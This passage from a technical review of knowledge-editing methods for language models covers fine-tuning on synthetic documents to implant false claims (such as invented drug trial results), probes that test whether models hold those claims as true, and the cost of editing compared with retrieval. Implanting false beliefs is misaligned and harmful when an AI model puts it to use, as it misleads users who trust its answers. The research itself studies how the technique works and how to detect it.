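They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to test how the model represents the claims. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the false claims as true after either prompting or training on documents. A stricter probe, trained on many implanted and natural facts, still identified most of the false claims, but it missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It may have identified the others by detecting traces of synthetic text, such as frequent words for surprise, so this doesn't prove that the model represents them as false.

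*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) combines prompting with this kind of training. It trains a model on synthetic documents that each follow a block of facts in the system prompt, with 200 to 500 documents per fact. The trained model sticks to prompted facts better than an untrained one, but under repeated challenge it still abandons them more often than a model trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

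### Which features of the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the description. The model answered direct questions about the claim about equally well in every case, but variety greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect tasks. This is the best evidence in these studies that variety itself helps, because the number of documents stayed the same.

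Stating the claim clearly and consistently helped much more than making the documents realistic or the people and institutions in them seem credible, both of which had little effect. The model usually began to answer in line with a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well at the same number of training steps. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 documents lowered the share of answers in line with the claim from 80% to 50%.

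The number of trained weights was less important. Adapters of rank 1 did poorly after one epoch but well after ten.

### Mentioning the fact where it doesn't belong

Training on thousands of documents about one subject can make the model bring it up when users ask about something else. One model was trained on documents claiming that the drug Relyvrio had done well in clinical trials. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model put the supposed trial results into the story. Slocum and colleagues counted such mentions in answers to related, distantly related and unrelated questions.

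The 40,000 ordinary web pages reduced the unwanted mentions of the subject. A second measure was to start each synthetic document with a fixed tag and leave the tag out of the loss. The model then learns to write about the subject when it sees the tag, while still learning the claim. Together, the two measures removed most of the unwanted mentions, though the model still brought up the subject slightly more often than before training. Penalising the KL divergence from the original model on web text also worked, but less well.

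These counts don't measure the same thing as the locality scores in earlier sections, because a model could never mention the subject and still answer unrelated questions less accurately.

### Stories and indirect questions

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) generates questions that make the model use a new fact. Suppose Robert Sterling becomes the head of McDonald's. Gemini 3 writes a short background story about the appointment. The model to be edited then lists related facts from its existing knowledge, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"

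The original model answers these questions with the story in its prompt and, as in HPSE, serves as the teacher. A copy with trainable LoRA adapters learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. The copy usually doesn't see the story, so it learns the content mainly from the teacher's answers.

The main experiments wrote all the facts into Qwen3-32B at once. FictBio contains realistic changes, such as new chief executives, while MQuAKE-CF contains implausible ones, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. The table shows, in order, accuracy on reworded direct questions, neighbouring facts that should not change, and questions that depend indirectly on the new fact. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

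| Method | FictBio | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 85.9 / 4.3 | 72.0 / 76.1 / 17.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct questions | 100 / 88.4 / 86.5 | 100 / 52.7 / 23.7 |
| Teacher's answers, direct questions | 98.2 / 91.7 / 88.7 | 99.3 / 61.2 / 36.0 |
| Teacher's answers, indirect questions | 99.4 / 90.4 / 93.8 | 96.6 / 83.3 / 89.0 |

Even ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions beats AlphaEdit by 82 points on FictBio's indirect questions. On MQuAKE-CF, it leads by only 6 points and damages neighbouring facts much more than AlphaEdit does. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't guarantee usable knowledge. Most of the improvement on MQuAKE-CF comes from training on indirect questions, the kind used in the test. When Gao and colleagues tried question forms that had not appeared in training, the FictBio score stayed at 94.1.

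AlphaEdit's accuracy also drops when the model reasons step by step before answering, from 96.5 to 17.5 on the original direct questions in FictBio. The edit depends on the internal state that the question produces, and reasoning puts other text between the question and the answer.

Reasoning can also undo fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy on indirect questions about the implausible facts from 89.0 to 43.6 when the teacher's training answers contained no reasoning. In one case, the model recalled the new fact, called it fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's full reasoning kept accuracy at 83.0. Slocum and colleagues saw no such drop in the same model, perhaps because they trained it on far more text about each claim or because their claims were easier to accept.

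Gao and colleagues tested whether the stories mattered by replacing them with isolated facts. Edit success and accuracy on indirect questions fell substantially, most of all when training included the teacher's reasoning. When the prompt gave only a fact, the teacher's output sometimes included a remark that the user wanted it to accept something that conflicted with real-world knowledge. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction. A story makes the change look more like ordinary news, which a model trained on such text may accept more readily.

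Halving the number of generated questions per fact made little difference. MMLU scores did not fall, but accuracy on neighbouring facts dropped from 97.0 to 90.4 on FictBio and from 96.5 to 83.3 on MQuAKE-CF. Gao and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

### Unequal data in the comparisons

The setup of the comparisons with AlphaEdit favours fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 million tokens of documents, prompted with a single system prompt, and gave AlphaEdit a list of short statements. AlphaEdit is designed for short facts, and they did not test UnKE or AnyEdit. They computed AlphaEdit's protected directions from 20,000 Wikipedia samples, a fifth of the number Fang and colleagues used.

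Slocum and colleagues tried giving AlphaEdit more data by writing many versions of each statement, but its results did not improve consistently. This is the closest any of these studies comes to treating the two kinds of method equally, though the extra versions were still single sentences with a marked subject and object. Short statements such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lost the context that connected them, while longer ones made the key noisier. Gao and colleagues left locate-and-edit methods out of their comparison of stories and isolated facts.

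Writing the full corpus into a model would be impractical with current locate-and-edit methods. At 40 tokens per chunk, 20 million tokens need 500,000 anchors, and AnyEdit* did badly in batches with 100 to 150 anchors. A smaller test would be feasible, because the rewrites that Tang and colleagues generated average about 190 tokens, so five rewrites of one passage need only about 25 anchors. Researchers could use AnyEdit* and FT-UKE separately to write the same five texts into copies of a model, then test each copy with questions about single facts.

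Locate-and-edit methods might benefit from the extra text too, as UnKE did when Wang and colleagues added generated questions and answers to the passage.

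## What each method costs

Editing a model requires preparation before the first edit, memory and time for each passage, and experiments to find good settings. Fine-tuning one matrix appears to require less of most of these than locate-and-edit methods do, although the evidence for long passages is largely indirect.

### Preparation before the first edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need statistics about the keys of ordinary text before they can edit a model. The usual procedure runs about 44 million tokens through the model for each edited layer (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*). On one NVIDIA A6000 GPU, this takes 6 hours per layer for GPT-J (about 36 hours for all the layers MEMIT edits) and 8 hours per layer for Llama-2-7B (about 40 hours in total).

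A model needs this preparation only once, so it matters less as the number of edits grows. Forty hours of preparation adds 144 seconds per passage if 1,000 passages are edited in, and less than 2 seconds per passage if there are 100,000.

Most of the sample is unnecessary. MEMIT inverts a square matrix as wide as a key, which requires only roughly as many independent keys as a key has entries (16,384 in GPT-J). Edits got worse when Gupta and colleagues used only this minimum, but with twice as many keys, GPT-J's results were nearly the same as with all 44 million tokens. For Llama-2-7B they recommend ten times the minimum, which is about 0.25% of the original sample and would cut 40 hours to around 6 minutes.

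Gupta and colleagues tested this on short facts, edited singly or in batches. They left sequential editing and the model's general abilities to later work. A small sample could harm both, because it contains fewer rare subjects, and MEMIT's weight update uses the matrix computed from that sample to protect other knowledge.

UnKE and AnyEdit* skip this stage by drawing 20 ordinary texts at each training step. FT-UKE uses no ordinary text, so it can start on a new model immediately.

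### Memory for Llama-3-8B

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, with 176 million in the three feed-forward matrices and 42 million in attention. The down-projection, one of the feed-forward matrices, has 59 million weights (14,336 × 4,096).

Training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per trained weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. Frozen weights take only 2 bytes each.

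| What the method trains | Trained weights | Memory for these weights | With the frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One down-projection (FT-UKE) | 59 million | 0.9 GB | 17 GB |
| One whole layer (UnKE, AnyEdit*) | 218 million | 3.5 GB | 19 GB |
| Every weight | 8 billion | 128 GB | 128 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which are small for a single passage. The next-token scores for 200 tokens take about 0.1 GB. Training one matrix or one layer could therefore fit on a 24 GB GPU. Full-parameter fine-tuning does not fit on an 80 GB GPU, so the user has to split the model across several GPUs or store the optimiser's numbers less precisely.

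Closed-form editors have no optimiser state for the weights, but they need the statistics matrix. For Llama-3-8B, this matrix has 14,336 × 14,336 entries, 3.5 times as many as the layer's down-projection. Jiang and colleagues store it in 32-bit precision, which takes 0.8 GB per layer, or 4.1 GB for the five layers they edit. A program can load one layer's matrix at a time, but a single matrix still takes almost as much memory as training the down-projection with Adam. AlphaEdit also needs a projection matrix of the same size for each layer.

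Yang and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they argue that these matrices make it practically infeasible to scale methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit to much larger models. A key in Qwen2.5-72B has 29,568 entries, so the matrix takes 3.5 GB per layer, compared with about 145 GB for the model itself. Preparation time is a bigger obstacle. If it grows in proportion to model size, processing the full sample for five layers would take more than two weeks on hardware of the same speed, but ten times the minimum sample would take about three hours.

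### Measured times

Jiang and colleagues timed locate-and-edit methods on single UnKEBench passages, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. These are the average seconds per passage:

| Base method | Whole passage at once | In chunks |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.37 | 21.14 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.25 | 22.03 |
| UnKE | 22.91 | 28.32 |

Chunking adds only about 5 seconds, even though it multiplies the number of searches for δ. If a typical passage fills three to five chunks, each extra search takes 1 to 3 seconds. The rest of the time must go to other work, such as solving for the weight changes or training layer 7. At 1 to 3 seconds per extra search, UnKE with chunking would need about 35 to 55 seconds for the longest EditEverything passage, which has 458 tokens and fills 12 chunks.

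Yang and colleagues timed both families, but on short facts. They wrote 3,000 facts from each of three datasets into three models, with these average times per fact:

| Method | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|
| Localized fine-tuning (LocFT-BF), their own code | 0.24 to 0.98 |
| Localized fine-tuning, LlamaFactory | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning, LlamaFactory | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| UltraEdit | 0.03 to 0.31 |
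| MEMIT | 8.70 to 11.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 9.46 to 14.18 |

Training speed can depend more on the software than on the number of trained weights. Full-parameter fine-tuning in LlamaFactory, a widely used training toolkit, is faster than training one matrix or layer in the researchers' own code. Within LlamaFactory, localized fine-tuning is about three to seven times faster than full-parameter fine-tuning.

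UltraEdit computes its weight changes in closed form with linear algebra and is even faster than LocFT-BF's original code, so closed-form updates are not inherently slow. However, UltraEdit wrote only 34% to 74% of the facts successfully, compared with about 99% for LocFT-BF.

Yang and colleagues attribute MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's slowness to the extra matrix calculations. The separate search for each δ probably slows them too. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit took between 3.3 and 6.9 seconds per fact when editing Llama 3 on an A100 in batches of 100 short facts. All 100 facts in a batch share the matrix calculation, but each needs its own search. AlphaEdit was faster than MEMIT in these tests but slower in Yang and colleagues' tests, so small differences between the two are not reliable.

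The times for passages and for short facts aren't comparable. In Llama, UnKE's 28.32 seconds is for an isolated edit of 100 tokens or more, while LocFT-BF's 0.27 seconds is an average over thousands of answers of a few words, trained in mini-batches. The roughly 100-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much faster fine-tuning is. Yang and colleagues also chose a different batch size for each method and do not name their GPU.

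Xiong and colleagues ran FT-UKE, UnKE and AnyEdit* on the same passages with the same kind of GPU (an NVIDIA H20), which would have allowed a direct comparison of run times, but they report none. Wu and colleagues, in their work on focused views, also used both families of methods to edit the same passages. Their addition to these methods, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the positions of earlier sentences during training so that the model relies on them less. They report that it adds a moderate amount of computation to an edit and none when the model answers questions. For locate-and-edit methods, the added computation includes another search for every sentence in the passage.

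Fine-tuning with FT-UKE might take about 1 to 3 seconds per passage on an A100, roughly a tenth of the time for UnKE with chunking. This is a rough guess from Jiang and colleagues' timings, based on the fact that one search uses 25 forward and backward passes, the same number as FT-UKE's entire training.

### Estimated steps for a 200-token passage

With the published settings, AnyEdit* takes 175 steps to write a 200-token passage into the model, while FT-UKE takes 25 steps for a passage of any length. AnyEdit* splits the passage into five 40-token chunks, runs 25 search steps for each, and then trains the layer for 50 steps.

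This estimate ignores the fact that steps differ in cost. A search for the second chunk only has to read the first 80 tokens, while FT-UKE reads all 200 every time. Training layer 7 requires only the bottom quarter of the network, but each step also processes 20 ordinary texts. If those texts have 100 tokens each, the amounts of reading are:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens read, converted to passes through the whole network |
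|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit*, five searches | 125 | 15,000 |
| AnyEdit*, training layer 7 | 50 | 25,000 |
| FT-UKE | 25 | 5,000 |

By this count, AnyEdit* processes eight times as many tokens as FT-UKE and takes seven times as many steps. The table leaves out the question, the backward passes and the fixed overhead of starting each step. A GPU takes much less than ten times as long to process 2,000 tokens as 200, so training the layer may be faster than it looks here.

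Long passages may need more than 25 steps, but even with 100, FT-UKE would take fewer than AnyEdit*.

### Finding the settings

The compute for a single edit doesn't include the experiments that produced the recipe. Xiong and colleagues compared 18 combinations of loss, layers and matrices on the 975 CounterFact passages from AKEW. If they used every passage for each combination, they made 17,550 edits. After each edit, the model also has to write answers to the original question, the reworded one and three locality questions, which may well take longer than the training.

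Yang and colleagues ran a larger search, over 160 locations in Llama-3-8B. At 0.27 seconds per fact, training on the 1,000 facts at every location comes to 12 hours. The search also required 160 rounds of tests on mathematics, general knowledge and translation, for which they used three benchmarks instead of their usual five to save computing time.

Other users can skip most of this work. Yang and colleagues applied their default rule, a down-projection in a later layer, without searching to Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has a different design where only some of the feed-forward weights process each token. After 1,000 edits, the model correctly answered 96.30% of the original questions and 40.70% of the reworded ones, and its benchmark average fell from 47.10 to 45.56. The default works well enough for the original questions, but a search might improve accuracy on the reworded ones.

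Locate-and-edit methods have more settings to adjust than gradient fine-tuning. For AnyEdit*, Jiang and colleagues list two learning rates, two step counts, a limit on the size of δ, the layer to edit, the number of ordinary texts, the chunk size and several others. The settings for FT-UKE are the layer, the matrix, the learning rate and the step count. But the AnyEdit* settings seem to transfer between models, since Jiang and colleagues changed only the chunk size and the layer at which they apply the loss when moving from Llama to Qwen.

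Halving the chunk size to 20 tokens would raise the number of searches for a 200-token passage from 5 to 10, adding about 5 to 15 seconds at the rate estimated above.

### The price of rewrites

Training on generated documents costs far more than training on the passage alone. The table shows what the generated text would cost at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens. Real prices vary widely between models, so the amounts are useful mainly for comparison.

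| Generated text | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 27 rewrites of one short passage | about 5,000 | half a cent |
| SPA's full set for one short passage | 600,000 | $0.60 |
| Synthetic documents for one false claim | 20 million | $20 |
| EntiGraph's corpus for 265 documents | 455 million | $455 |

EntiGraph also incurs input charges because it sends the source document to GPT-4 Turbo again for every pair or triple of entities. SPA can avoid API charges, since Qwen2.5-7B generated its own training texts, but it still requires GPU time.

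Training on the result can also take a lot of compute. Full training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token. For Llama-3-8B, two passes through EntiGraph's 455 million tokens take about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or around 100 hours on one A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. That is 22 minutes for each source document of about 5,000 tokens. The estimate leaves out the general web text and any trial runs.

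### Retrieving the text instead

The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. To add a passage, the system stores about a kilobyte of text and computes one search vector. An edited down-projection takes up 117 MB if stored separately. When the information changes, the user replaces the document instead of editing the model again.

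Retrieval adds processing time to each question because the model has to read the retrieved text. For short additions, the delay is hardly noticeable. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), adding 16 positions to prompts of about nine tokens changed the time to generate 12 tokens by no more than 5%, which is within normal variation. A model processes its prompt in parallel but generates the answer one token at a time, so generation takes most of the time.

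A longer passage takes more compute to process, but processing it once still takes much less than an edit. FT-UKE runs the passage through the model 25 times, and the backward passes add perhaps half as much compute again, so the edit takes about as much compute as processing the passage 38 times. Compared with pasting the passage into every prompt, the edit saves compute after about 40 questions, or after about 10 if the system would otherwise retrieve four passages of the same length each time. The break-even point would be higher for systems that store and reuse the model's processed version of a passage.

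The break-even point is much higher with SPA's full set of rewrites, because generating 600,000 tokens and training every weight on them once takes as much computing as reading a 150-token passage about 16,000 times.

These sums assume that retrieval finds the right text and that both approaches answer equally well. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared their accuracy on 513 dated facts from 2024 and 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a given day. They measured neither running time nor tokens, but the number of model calls gives some idea of the cost. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

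| Method | Model calls per question | One dated fact | Several dates | Events before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 45.95 |
| MEMIT | 1 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 25.23 |
| LoRA | 1 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 35.14 |
| Retrieval, one search | 1 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 10.81 |
| Retrieval, repeated searches | up to 3 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 6.31 |
| Chronos | at least 4 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 50.45 |

Retrieving four documents with a single search works better than LoRA on new facts, uses the same number of model calls, and needs no training. It does poorly on older events, probably because the prompt tells the model to use only the retrieved facts and the document collection starts in 2024.

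Chronos, the method Liu and colleagues propose, also uses the model's own knowledge of earlier events and arranges all the facts by date. It does best on every kind of question, but it calls the model separately to analyse the question, recall older events, look for missing evidence and write the answer. If a system answers many questions about the same few texts, those extra calls could soon use more compute than an edit.
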